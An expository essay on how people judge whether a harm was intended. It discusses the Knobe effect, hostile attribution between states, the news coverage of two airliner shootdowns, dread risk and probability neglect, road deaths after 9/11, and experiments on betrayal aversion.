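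Díaz and colleagues prefer a version of the blame-motivation explanation that doesn't depend on anger, in which people want to blame the chairman and call the harm intentional to justify it. In all three studies, people who held the character more responsible for the harm also rated it as more intentional, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.68. But seeing a harm as intentional also increases blame, so these correlations would appear even if wanting to blame had no effect on judgments of intent. The evidence against mild anger as the cause is therefore clearer than the evidence for a desire to blame.

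Some researchers deny that there is any bias. Knobe came to argue that moral considerations are part of what "intentionally" means. *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, by Pettit and Knobe, reports the same asymmetry for concepts other than intention, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to that word. Others point out that someone who breaks a norm reveals more about himself than someone who keeps it. Companies have many reasons to avoid polluting, so a chairman who goes ahead must care very little about the harm. On these views, his critics understand his state of mind and disagree with philosophers only about what to call it.

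### Guessing at an unknown motive

The chairman and Alex say what they are thinking. In real life, observers often don't know whether the person foresaw the harm, so the Knobe effect doesn't explain how observers distinguish an attack from an accident.

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that when an action has several effects, people infer the person's goal using prior knowledge about which intentions are likely. They connect this with the presumption of innocence in law. People who presume that their friends' intentions are innocent may not presume the same of their enemies.

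Here is an example with invented numbers. A naval patrol boat rams a fishing boat at night, and witnesses say that it didn't slow down. Suppose this is three times as likely if the ramming was deliberate as if it was an accident. An observer thinks that 2 per cent of such collisions are deliberate when a friendly navy causes them, and 20 per cent when a rival does. After hearing the witnesses, the observer should put the chance of a deliberate ramming at

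- friendly navy: (0.02 × 3) / (0.02 × 3 + 0.98) = about 6 per cent
- rival navy: (0.20 × 3) / (0.20 × 3 + 0.80) = about 43 per cent

From the same testimony, the observer almost clears one navy but gives close to even odds that the other rammed the boat on purpose. This reasoning is correct if rivals really do ram boats ten times as often. But if the true figure for the rival is 5 per cent rather than 20, the answer should be about 14 per cent, and the observer has overestimated the chance of an attack threefold without misreading any of the evidence. Whether it is fair to suspect rivals first therefore depends largely on where the 20 per cent comes from.

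### Why rivals seem to plan everything

Psychologists call reading hostility into an act that could have an innocent explanation "hostile attribution". In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) argued that governments do this to one another. He proposed that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and that when another state's action hurts them, they tend to believe it was meant to.

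Jervis also proposed that leaders see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. He repeated this claim in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, where he traced the tendency to a "drive to squeeze complex and unrelated events into a coherent pattern" (quoted in Yuqi's wiki, a set of reading notes). A government that believes its rival follows a single plan will find it hard to believe that the rival has accidents.

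The article also gives a more ordinary reason. Officials know about the quarrels, compromises and disobeyed orders within their own government, but they see only what a foreign government ends up doing. They find it simpler to suppose that someone intended the result, even though they know that this wouldn't explain their own policies. This can happen without enmity. Jervis notes that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united.

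In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy. Similarly, early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany were both trying to limit their bombing. Neither could bomb as accurately as it thought, so neither realised what damage its raids were doing. People under the bombs could easily have mistaken a miss for a decision to abandon the limits.

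Experience with danger can also raise suspicion. Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He adds that it is unclear which group was more accurate, because training may teach people to notice real violence or to imagine it. He compares the advanced students to professional diplomats, who seldom mistake an aggressor for a peaceful state but often make the opposite error.

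The police students are about as close as these experiments come to officials. Knobe tested people in a park, and Chu and colleagues and Díaz and colleagues tested students or paid volunteers online. For leaders and diplomats, Jervis relies mainly on historical cases. These show that such errors happen and can matter a great deal, but they are a weaker guide to how often leaders make them. A historian has to know what the rival really intended, and false alarms that led to a crisis attract more attention than occasions when officials correctly dismissed a suspicion. Jervis's claim that unfounded suspicion is more common than unfounded trust is therefore a judgment about the historical record rather than a count of cases. Neville Chamberlain, who was slow to recognise Hitler's intentions, is a famous exception.

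### Two airliners

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In each case the government responsible said its forces had mistaken the airliner for a military or spy aircraft.

A 1991 study by the political scientist Robert Entman compared American news coverage of the two events. The figures below come from The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran*, an opinion piece that draws on the study and strongly criticizes American policy.

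| | Korean Air Lines 007 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired | Soviet fighter | American warship |
| Deaths | 269 | 290 |
| What the government said it took the airliner for | Spy plane | Fighter jet |
| Pages in Time and Newsweek in two weeks | 51 | 20 |
| New York Times articles in two weeks | 286 | 102 |
| Typical words in the Washington Post and New York Times | "brutal", "barbaric", "deliberate", "murderous" | "mistaken", "tragic", "understandable", "justified" |

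The Soviet case got more than two and a half times as much coverage, although fewer people died. Entman found that its coverage "emphasized the moral bankruptcy and guilt of the perpetrating nation", while reports on the Iranian airliner focused on how hard it is to operate complex military technology. According to *MH17 Incident*, a student thesis on a later shootdown, Entman labelled the two approaches "murder" and "technical glitch".

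Editorials in the New York Times differed just as much. In 1983 the newspaper saw "no conceivable excuse for any nation shooting down a harmless airliner". In 1988 it called the American shootdown "nonetheless an accident", asked readers to imagine themselves in the captain's position, and suggested that Iran might share responsibility.

The words "deliberate" and "mistaken" can both describe the same act. If both governments were telling the truth about the mistaken identity, both crews fired deliberately and killed civilians by mistake, so a journalist could accurately have used either word for either event. American newspapers tended to describe the Soviet case by the decision to fire and the American case by the error behind it.

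But the cases weren't equal, and some of the differences may justify part of the contrast:

- **Combat.** The New York Times described the American shootdown as taking place in a combat zone, during an action that Iran had started. The Soviet Union was at peace with South Korea and the United States, although the Korean airliner was flying over sensitive military installations.
- **Identification.** A fighter pilot can fly close enough to look at an aircraft, even if darkness makes this harder, while a ship's crew has to depend mainly on instruments. A mistake is easier to believe in the second situation.
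- **Location.** The Korean airliner was off course and in Soviet airspace. The *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters, although the United States at first claimed otherwise. This difference favours the Soviet Union.
- **Aftermath.** The United States first denied responsibility and then made two false claims about the ship's position and the airliner's descent. It later admitted that they were untrue, expressed "deep regret" and paid $61.8 million to the victims' families.
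- **Audience.** The Korean flight had left from New York, so American newspapers had a reason to cover it more, whoever had fired.

American readers in 1983 also had bad information. According to Herman's *Lie Truths*, a polemic against the New York Times, the newspaper accepted the American government's claim that the Soviets knew the aircraft was civilian, and took five years to acknowledge that this was wrong. Anyone who believed the claim had good reason to call the shootdown murder. But that doesn't explain why officials made the claim or why editors believed it so readily.

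Two cases can't separate rivalry from these other differences, and counting words in newspapers doesn't measure what readers thought. Still, given the location of the aircraft and the death tolls, we would, if anything, expect harsher coverage of the American shootdown. The comparison is decent evidence that nationality affected how journalists described the two events, but it doesn't show by how much.

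Governments don't always assume that a rival intended harm. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, American intelligence officials said they believed separatists had fired it by mistake, according to a thesis on the case.

### Retaliating for an accident

A country that mistakes a rival's accident for an attack may retaliate, and the appendix to *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* describes how this can end cooperation. Suppose two states each cooperate as long as the other does, and punish every violation. One accidentally harms the other, which thinks the harm was deliberate and retaliates. The first state knows that it meant no harm, so it considers the punishment unprovoked and retaliates in turn. Their cooperation collapses even though both states followed their rule and the original harm was an accident.

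The problem gets worse if each side also excuses its own acts. If two navies each accidentally damaged three of the other's ships in a year, an impartial observer would count six accidents. But if each government classed its rival's acts as attacks and its own as mistakes, it would count three attacks against it and none by it. Both could then sincerely describe their next step as restrained.

Jervis himself pointed out that correcting this tendency isn't always in a government's interest. Leaders have to consider how bad each error would be as well as how likely it is. Wrongly suspecting a peaceful state may cause needless tension and an arms race, but a country that wrongly trusts an aggressor may lose its independence. An official who treats doubtful cases as hostile may therefore be choosing the less harmful error.

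This objection can be made exact. If *M* is the cost of taking an attack for an accident and *F* is the cost of taking an accident for an attack, then responding as if to an attack is worthwhile when its probability is greater than

F / (F + M)

In the patrol boat example, the suspicious observer put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 43 per cent, when the right answer was 14. Suppose the response is to escort fishing boats for a month, and that failing to escort them after a real attack would be nine times as bad as escorting them unnecessarily. The threshold for acting is then 10 per cent. Both estimates are above it, so the exaggerated suspicion does no harm. Suppose instead that the response is to sink the patrol boat, and that letting a real attack go unanswered would be only twice as bad as sinking an innocent crew's boat. The threshold rises to 33 per cent, so the suspicious observer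 would sink the boat when someone with accurate beliefs would not.

The objection therefore works well for minor, reversible precautions and much less well for retaliation. It also defends *acting* as if a rival were hostile, which doesn't require believing that the rival is. An official can order the escort while telling the minister that the collision was probably an accident. In practice, acting and believing are hard to keep separate, because the rival sees only the escort. Jervis warned that leaders often fail to notice when another state is acting out of fear of them. If the rival responds to the escort by sending more patrol boats, the official will see more evidence of hostility, some of it now real.

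## How fear of attack weakens attention to probability

An official deciding whether to sink the patrol boat has to compare the probability of an attack with a threshold. If he is frightened enough, he may not care whether that probability is 14 per cent or 43 per cent. Psychologists have studied how fear affects judgments of risk since the 1970s, but their early work was on hazards such as power stations and food colouring rather than on enemies.

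### What makes a hazard dreaded

In a 1978 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people in Oregon rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, motor vehicles and handguns, on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread.

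Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many related ratings, reduced them to two. In 1987 Slovic described a larger version of the study in *Science*, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. One dimension was dread, which combined lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

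Nuclear reactor accidents scored very high on dread and fairly high on unfamiliarity, while car accidents scored much lower on dread and are familiar to everyone. The 81 hazards were mostly technologies, chemicals and everyday activities, so the evidence on terrorism and natural disasters comes from other studies. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people may dread terrorism more than accidents at work and see it as less controllable, which could as much as double the value of preventing a death. *Understanding Terrorism Risk Perception And Improving Risk Communication* (Burns) summarises experiments and surveys in which terrorism consistently aroused more fear and anger than natural disasters and seemed riskier. Participants explained that they felt little control, and that terrorist groups keep planning and can wait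 for an opportunity.

The nine original characteristics did not include whether anyone intended the harm. An attack can score high on dread because exposure to it is involuntary and the harm is hard to control and possibly catastrophic. The same is true of a reactor meltdown, so a high score doesn't show that people are responding to malice.

Dread is sometimes reasonable. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) simulated populations and found that a disaster that kills many people at once reduces a population more over time than the same number of deaths spread out. They expected the difference to be greatest when the victims were children and young adults, who would otherwise have gone on to have children. This would have given a small band of hunter-gatherers good reason to fear sudden mass death in particular, but it gives someone in a city of millions much less reason to avoid trains.

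### Ignoring the odds

In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people respond to how bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. People picture the worst case in much the same way whether the odds are 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. They then demand protection that the odds may not justify, and a few attacks can have a very large effect on public policy. Sunstein still saw some value in governments reducing the fear, because fear is itself a harm.

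Neglecting the odds is different from overestimating them, because hearing the true figure may calm someone who overestimates the odds but won't calm someone who neglects them. Phillips and Pohl report that people greatly overestimate their chance of being harmed by terrorism. Phillips and Pohl also think that, for many people, the familiar comparison with deaths from falling furniture misses something about terrorism, so some people who reject it may understand the odds.

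The best-known experiment on probability neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). They asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money when the loss became 99 times as likely, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock after the same increase in likelihood. Most of the $7 was for getting rid of the possibility of a shock, however small.

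The evidence for this effect is mixed. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, note that a large replication project, Many Labs 2, found the opposite. The project repeated the original article's experiment in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, not the one on shocks, so it doesn't directly refute the shock result. But its finding is a reason to doubt that strong emotion always makes people less sensitive to probability.

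Frightened people still respond to some evidence about probability. In a study in California and Spain, Weiss described a plot to give terrorists across the country shoulder-fired missiles for use against airliners. Participants felt only moderate fear and would still have taken most of their planned flights. In a second study, in California and Israel, the story included missile attacks on aircraft over three weeks. Participants reported great fear and cancelled flights. This was reasonable, because an attack that has happened is much better evidence of danger than a plot. Probability neglect is more plausibly a failure to distinguish between small chances than a failure to notice that the danger has grown.

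However, small probabilities matter most for most security budgets. Suppose an attack would kill 200 people, and a new precaution cuts its yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the precaution is worth $1.8 million a year, and a second precaution against the remaining risk is worth at most $200,000 a year. Someone who thinks only of the 200 deaths doesn't notice that the first precaution reduced the risk, and may pay as much for the second.

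### The same deaths from different causes

*Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike* describes a survey of students in San Diego County in which Burns and Slovic tested how much the cause of a disaster matters. The students read about an incident at a local theme park. The 16 scenarios varied in whether the incident was terrorism, whether it involved an explosion or an infectious disease, who the victims were, and whether 0, 15 or 495 people died. The scenarios without terrorism included accidents and deliberate crimes, and some involved negligence. The terrorists wanted either to free prisoners or simply to spread fear, and some died in their own attacks.

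Participants answered questions that included how much at risk they would feel, on a nine-point scale, and whether they would avoid public places or stay home from work. Whether the event was terrorism and the type of hazard influenced the answers most, followed by whether it involved suicide or negligence, then the motive and the choice of victim. Once the analysis accounted for these, the number of deaths made little difference.

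In *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, Slovic (2016) reports that people who read about terrorism felt more at risk, less able to protect themselves, and more inclined to leave the area. They trusted first responders less but government officials more. Reading about anthrax rather than a bomb shifted responses in much the same way, except that it lowered trust in both first responders and officials.

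So the type of hazard mattered as well as terrorism. The effect of terrorism doesn't isolate the effect of intent, because the comparison group includes criminals who bomb the park, and they also mean to do harm. Some of the difference probably came from the idea of an international organisation that might strike again. The effect of motive doesn't isolate intent either, because "motive" meant accident or crime in some scenarios and two kinds of terrorist demand in others.

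The small effect of casualties concerns damage, not probability, because the incident had already happened in every scenario. The study's design may partly explain why the effect was small. Someone who read only that 15 people died had no reason to think of 495. People who compared the two versions might well have reacted more strongly to the larger number.

Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, then used the survey to build a computer simulation of a city with a million adults. Each of three events killed 500 people:

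| Event | Assumed strength of the danger signal | Assumed length of investigation | Adults still fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44 per cent |
| Bomb attack | 0.8 | 30 days | 24 per cent |
| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20 per cent |

At first, the explosive attack and the anthrax attack caused about equal fear, and the accidental explosion caused much less. After two months, the two explosions were only four percentage points apart, while the two attacks were 20 points apart, mainly because the anthrax investigation took longer. This suggests that intent matters most in the first days, and that the type of hazard and the wait for answers matter more later.

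These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of real people, and Burns and Slovic chose many of its inputs themselves, using the survey, conversations with first responders and their own judgment. In the equation for the intensity of the investigation, which drives news coverage and fear, the danger signal has a weight of 0.85 and casualties only 0.1, so the model couldn't have shown that deaths matter much. Burns and Slovic note that their 44 per cent matches a national survey two months after September 11, but that the two figures may measure fear differently. One match is also weak evidence for a model with so many adjustable inputs. The results depended heavily on how quickly the community reassured people after the anthrax attack. When it took one day, 20 per cent were fearful two months later, and when it took five days, 62 per cent were. That difference is larger than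 any between the three events.

Not knowing the source of a threat can also make it seem riskier. Rosoff, John and Prager (2012), in *Flu, Risks, and Videotape*, showed 600 people simulated local news reports covering 15 days of a flu epidemic. Half of the participants lived near Washington, DC, and half near Los Angeles. The virus came from a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an unknown source, and the outbreak was either local or on the opposite coast. As the epidemic grew, people saw less risk when the source was an attack or an accident than when it was unknown, and they were less likely to avoid other people and places.

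The terrorist release did not frighten people most, as it should have if intent were what they mainly feared. People who don't know the cause may imagine the worst, or assume that a threat nobody understands can't be stopped. New Yorkers waiting for news of Flight 587 didn't know the cause either, and some of their relief the next day may have come from having an explanation.

In Burns's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles*, a national panel read about a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, that killed 180 people in the city's financial district, and about an earthquake that killed 195 in the area. In both cases, officials declared the area safe after 30 days. People were much more concerned about the bomb, and more reluctant to visit or do business with the city after it, although it killed slightly fewer people. But the bomb also involved radiation, which people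 can't see and which may harm them years later, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of intent from the effect of the hazard.

Burns put the answers into an economic model of Los Angeles. In the model, people's avoidance of the city cost about $15 for every dollar of output lost to deaths, injuries and interrupted business. That estimate depends on people doing what they said they would, but it shows how an attack could cost far more than an earthquake with the same death toll, even if the extra fear were entirely mistaken.

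Deliberate harm also provokes a different mix of emotions. In Burns's summary of the wider research, people reacted to terrorism first with anger, then fear and then sadness, but to the Haiti earthquake almost entirely with sadness. In tightly controlled experiments, people whom researchers had made angry tended to see less risk, but in surveys during real events, angrier people saw more. A frightening event can cause both the anger and the sense of risk, so the surveys don't show that anger makes a threat seem larger.

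None of these results gives a percentage for intent, and most don't test probability neglect. A direct test would have some participants read about an attack and others about an accident, with a yearly chance of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If fear of attack weakens attention to probability, the hundredfold difference in odds should affect people's answers less in the attack group. Without such a test, we have good evidence that attacks frighten people and some evidence that fear makes people neglect the odds, but only indirect evidence that people neglect them more for attacks than for accidents.

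### Driving instead of flying

After September 11, millions of Americans avoided flying. Passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than in October 2000, and 12 per cent fewer in December than a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2006) argued in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that some of these people drove instead and that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads as a result.

No records show who chose to drive instead of fly, so Gigerenzer looked for indirect signs. The first was a rise in driving, especially on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table gives the change in miles driven from the same months a year earlier:

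| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9 per cent | +1.0 per cent |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8 per cent | +5.2 per cent |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1 per cent | +3.7 per cent |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9 per cent | +2.2 per cent |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5 per cent | −0.2 per cent |

The second sign was a rise in fatal crashes. For his baseline, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine crashes, because the first eight months of 2001 were slightly above that average. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than the baseline. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 additional deaths, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights. Gigerenzer stressed that this was an estimate and that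 this kind of study can't rule out every other explanation.

The extra crashes come to about 125 a month. In the baseline years, the largest deviation from a month's average was typically about 115, so a single month with 125 extra crashes would be weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because crashes were above the baseline in all 12 months.

The last row of the mileage table is less convincing as evidence that driving had returned to normal after a year, which is how Gigerenzer read it. The row compares late 2002 with late 2001, when driving was already unusually high. A change of −0.2 per cent on rural interstates means people were driving almost as much on those roads as they had just after the attacks. If crashes returned to normal while driving didn't, extra driving can't fully explain the deaths.

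Su and colleagues (2009), whose work Ayton and colleagues review, disagreed about both the driving and the deaths. They found that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970, so a rise of 2.8 or 2.9 per cent was not unusual. They found an increase in traffic deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse, which could explain the extra deaths even if nobody had switched from planes to cars.

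In 2012 Gigerenzer and a co-author replied with figures for each state. In late 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per person from a year earlier, against an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with many highways or cars per person, and deaths rose where driving did, whether or not the state was near New York. This is fairly good evidence against the stress explanation, since stress should have been worst near the attacks. Su's main test of mileage compared only three months in each of three years, so it could easily have missed a real increase.

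After controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, attribute 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in all. If "late 2001" means October to December, that is about 980 deaths in three months, almost three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. So the evidence for extra deaths is good, but their number is quite uncertain.

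It is also uncertain how many of these deaths resulted from fear. New security checks made flying slower and more annoying, and some people may have driven to avoid the queues. Those who died driving for this reason would have died because of the government's response to the attacks, even if they weren't afraid of terrorists.

By a rough calculation, those who did drive out of fear made a large mistake. Gigerenzer cites research that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. A 600-mile drive is then about 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces, so driving would have been safer only if the attacks had made flying more than 50 times as dangerous as before. Nobody could rule this out in October 2001, and fourteen weeks after the attacks someone tried and failed to blow up another American airliner. But a fiftyfold increase would have required frequent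 successful attacks, and few travellers can have worked out that their choice implied this. Their behaviour is consistent with either probability neglect or a huge overestimate of the chance of an attack.

It also does not isolate the effect of intent. Gigerenzer's explanation, that people avoid events that kill many at once, would also apply to a series of accidental crashes.

### Madrid and London

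Fear alone does not seem to explain the extra deaths. After bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people on 11 March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no increase in road deaths. Road traffic also fell. This may be because Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and good public transport, and its people had lived through decades of bombings.

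On 7 July 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus in London killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used figures from earlier years to predict how people would have travelled without the attacks. Over the following nine months, Londoners made 7.1 per cent fewer underground journeys than predicted, while counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6 per cent higher. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were killed or injured than predicted, an increase of 15.4 per cent. Car casualties didn't rise. Driving in central London was expensive and parking was scarce, so a bicycle was a more practical alternative to the underground than a car.

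Fear is easier to separate from inconvenience in London than in the United States, because security checks didn't slow the underground and full service had resumed by early August. But most of the 214 casualties were presumably injuries, so we can't compare them directly with the 52 deaths. The effect is only just statistically significant, and nobody knows whether the new cyclists were the passengers who had stopped using the underground. The evidence from the three cities suggests that fear leads people to avoid the place or vehicle under attack, and that how many die as a result depends mainly on what they use instead.

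### Nuclear power, a dreaded accident

People also dread some hazards that involve no enemy, such as nuclear power. In early psychometric research, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The laypeople were thinking of a rare catastrophe, and gave it far more weight than the experts thought its probability justified. They didn't think nuclear power killed many people in an average year.

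Nobody needs to intend such a catastrophe. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, class the Chernobyl disaster with events that follow technological failure or unintentional human error. A harm can also be deliberate without causing dread, like the chief executive's secret plan to cost his employees money:

| | Little dread | Strong dread |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wanted the harm | Car crash | Reactor accident |
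| Someone wanted the harm | A secret plan to cut employees' pay | Anthrax attack |

Comparing the two cases in a column better isolates the effect of intent, and comparing the two in a row better isolates the effect of dread. Comparing an anthrax attack with a car crash mixes the two effects, as people do when they compare deaths from terrorism with deaths on the road.

Nuclear power is an imperfect example of a hazard that people dread without imagining an enemy. Li, Fuhrmann and colleagues analysed an August 2009 telephone survey that asked 924 American adults whether nuclear power plants make a terrorist attack with nuclear weapons or materials more likely. People who believe they do may be thinking partly of attackers when they say they fear a plant. Some people may also associate reactors with nuclear war.

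Cui, Rosoff and John (2018), in *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions*, kept the dreaded hazard the same and varied its cause. Their 773 participants read about a nuclear plant that lost coolant but avoided disaster after a software failure, a cyberattack by terrorists or an earthquake. People felt worse, saw more risk and wanted to avoid the area more when the cause came from outside the plant, as with the earthquake, than from inside, as with the software failure. Uncertainty about a future radiation leak had a similar effect. An earthquake has no intentions, so malice can't fully explain why outside causes frightened people more. Perhaps people thought that the plant's operators can repair software but can't prevent an earthquake.

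## Betrayal aversion: the added cost of being harmed by someone trusted

People who live near a nuclear plant depend on its guards. If a guard sabotages the cooling system, the neighbours may face the same radiation as if an earthquake had damaged it, but someone they relied on has also let them down. Betrayal aversion means demanding better odds before accepting a risk when the loss could come from a trusted person or safeguard rather than from chance. Economists have tried to measure it with games played for small sums of money, and consumer researchers have asked people about airbags.

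### Trusting a stranger with the decision

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested whether relying on a stranger feels different from placing a bet with the same payoffs. Each player could take a guaranteed $10, which also gave an anonymous partner $10, or let the partner decide. The partner could then give them each $15, or take $22 and leave the player $8.

For someone who cares only about the average payoff, letting the partner decide is worthwhile if the probability *p* of an equal split is high enough:

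15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

The experimenters asked each player for a minimum acceptable probability, which is how likely an equal split would have to be for the player to let the partner decide. Simply asking whether players would trust the partner would have mixed up how much they dislike betrayal with how often they expect it. If the share of partners who had chosen the equal split was at least as high as the player's figure, the partner's choice decided the payoffs. If it was lower, the player and the partner each got $10. Players had no reason to lie, just as a buyer who tells an agent the most she would pay for a house gains nothing by lying if the asking price is already fixed.

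Other players faced a matched lottery. They also had a partner, who stood to get $10, $15 or $22, but a marble from an urn determined the outcome. Because the partner's payoffs were the same in both games, generosity or envy should have affected both equally. A third group played the lottery alone. The table shows the answers of 85 players in the Boston area:

| What determined the outcome | Average minimum acceptable probability | Median |
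|---|---|---|
| The partner's choice | 54 per cent | 50 per cent |
| A marble, with a partner who also got paid | 32 per cent | 29 per cent |
| A marble, with no partner | 37 per cent | 30 per cent |

Players who relied on a marble draw required a chance of success not far above break-even. Those who relied on a person required a chance 22 percentage points higher than in the matched lottery, a difference called the betrayal premium.

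Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) give a formula that converts the premium into a cost. Let the $15 outcome be worth 1, the $8 outcome 0 and the certain $10 some value *s* in between. In the lottery, the minimum acceptable probability is *s*. If betrayal makes the $8 outcome worse by an amount *b*, the minimum acceptable probability becomes

(*s* + *b*) / (1 + *b*)

With the Boston averages of 0.32 and 0.54, *b* is about 0.48. If every dollar between $8 and $15 counts equally, *b* is worth about $3.35. A betrayed player received $2 less than the certain $10, so by this rough calculation the betrayal hurt more than losing the money.

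### The same game in six countries

Bohnet, Greig and their co-authors added students from five more countries, for a total of 833 participants including the partners. Across all six countries, players asked for an average probability of 55 per cent when a person decided and 40 per cent in the matched lottery.

| Country | Person decides | Lottery decides | Premium in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
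| Oman | 72 | 47 | 25 |
| United States | 54 | 32 | 22 |
| Turkey | 49 | 33 | 16 |
| Switzerland | 51 | 40 | 11 |
| China | 58 | 49 | 9 |
| Brazil | 51 | 43 | 8 |

The premium was positive in every country but not statistically significant in China or Brazil. Each average comes from only 21 to 49 students, so the ranking of the countries is uncertain.

It helps to separate betrayal aversion from distrust, because people can expect strangers to cheat without finding it especially painful when they do. Surveys consistently find that Brazilians are among the least trusting people in the world, yet their premium was the smallest of the six.

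Bohnet and colleagues go well beyond their data when they conclude that political leaders would rather run a 1 per cent risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8 per cent risk of being killed by a subordinate. That would mean leaders consider murder by a subordinate at least 25 per cent worse than accidental death. This may be true, but experiments in which students play for a few dollars can't establish it.

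### Does the partner have to know what he is doing?

Players might ask for better odds from a person simply because they dislike giving up control to someone else. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that their data couldn't exclude this. Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, tested it at Bocconi University in Milan with 156 players and the same payoffs. They varied what the partner could do and know. Except in the first version, the outcome depended on a choice among 17 cells, each of which contained either the equal split or the selfish one. The average minimum acceptable probabilities were:

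- **54 per cent** when the partner chose directly between the two splits
- **37 per cent** when the partner knew the stakes but had to pick a cell without seeing what was in it
- **50 per cent** when the partner picked a cell without knowing that there was a game
- **47 per cent** when a random device picked the cell

Players asked for much lower odds when the partner might have wanted to cheat but couldn't foresee the result. This suggests that the premium depends on the partner's ability to betray them knowingly. If players simply disliked giving up control to a person, they would have asked for high odds in all of the first three versions.

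The 37 per cent is odd, though, because it is also well below the figure for the random device. Butler and Miller had predicted the opposite, and each version had only about 40 players. The difference between a partner who chose directly and the random device was 7 points and barely significant. Humphrey and Mondorf (2014) found that players disliked relying on a partner who couldn't intend the outcome just as much as relying on one who could. In their version, the outcome depended on whether the partner guessed correctly whether the player's birth year was odd or even. Butler and Miller object that players may have thought partners could guess this better than chance, in which case the partner still had some control.

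### Airbags that kill

People may feel betrayed by a safety device even though it can't intend anything. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes a 2003 study of this by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which participants chose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, drivers of one car had a 2 per cent risk of dying. Drivers of the other had a 1 per cent risk, plus a 0.01 per cent risk that the airbag's force would kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

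The car with the dangerous airbag is much safer overall. In 100,000 serious accidents, 1,010 of its drivers would die, compared with 2,000 drivers of the other car. Yet when Koehler and Gershoff gave people this kind of choice in a later study, most avoided the safer airbag, according to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*. They accepted 1,000 additional deaths from the crash itself to avoid 10 caused by the airbag. Judged only by how bad the deaths are, this choice is justified only if a death caused by an airbag is at least 100 times as bad as one caused by the crash.

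Koehler and Gershoff (2003) also studied human protectors. Participants saw treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. They also thought that people whose job is to prevent harm, such as day-care workers, should be punished more severely for crimes like child abuse. The officer and the conductor both commit treason deliberately, so intent can't explain the difference, but only the officer has a duty to protect the country.

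Time reported that the later study, Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?*, consisted of five experiments with 120 to 246 volunteers each. Volunteers were more willing to choose the safer product when the possible betrayal was an omission rather than an action, and when the researchers added positive imagery or showed the risks visually. They were also more willing to choose it for someone else than for themselves.

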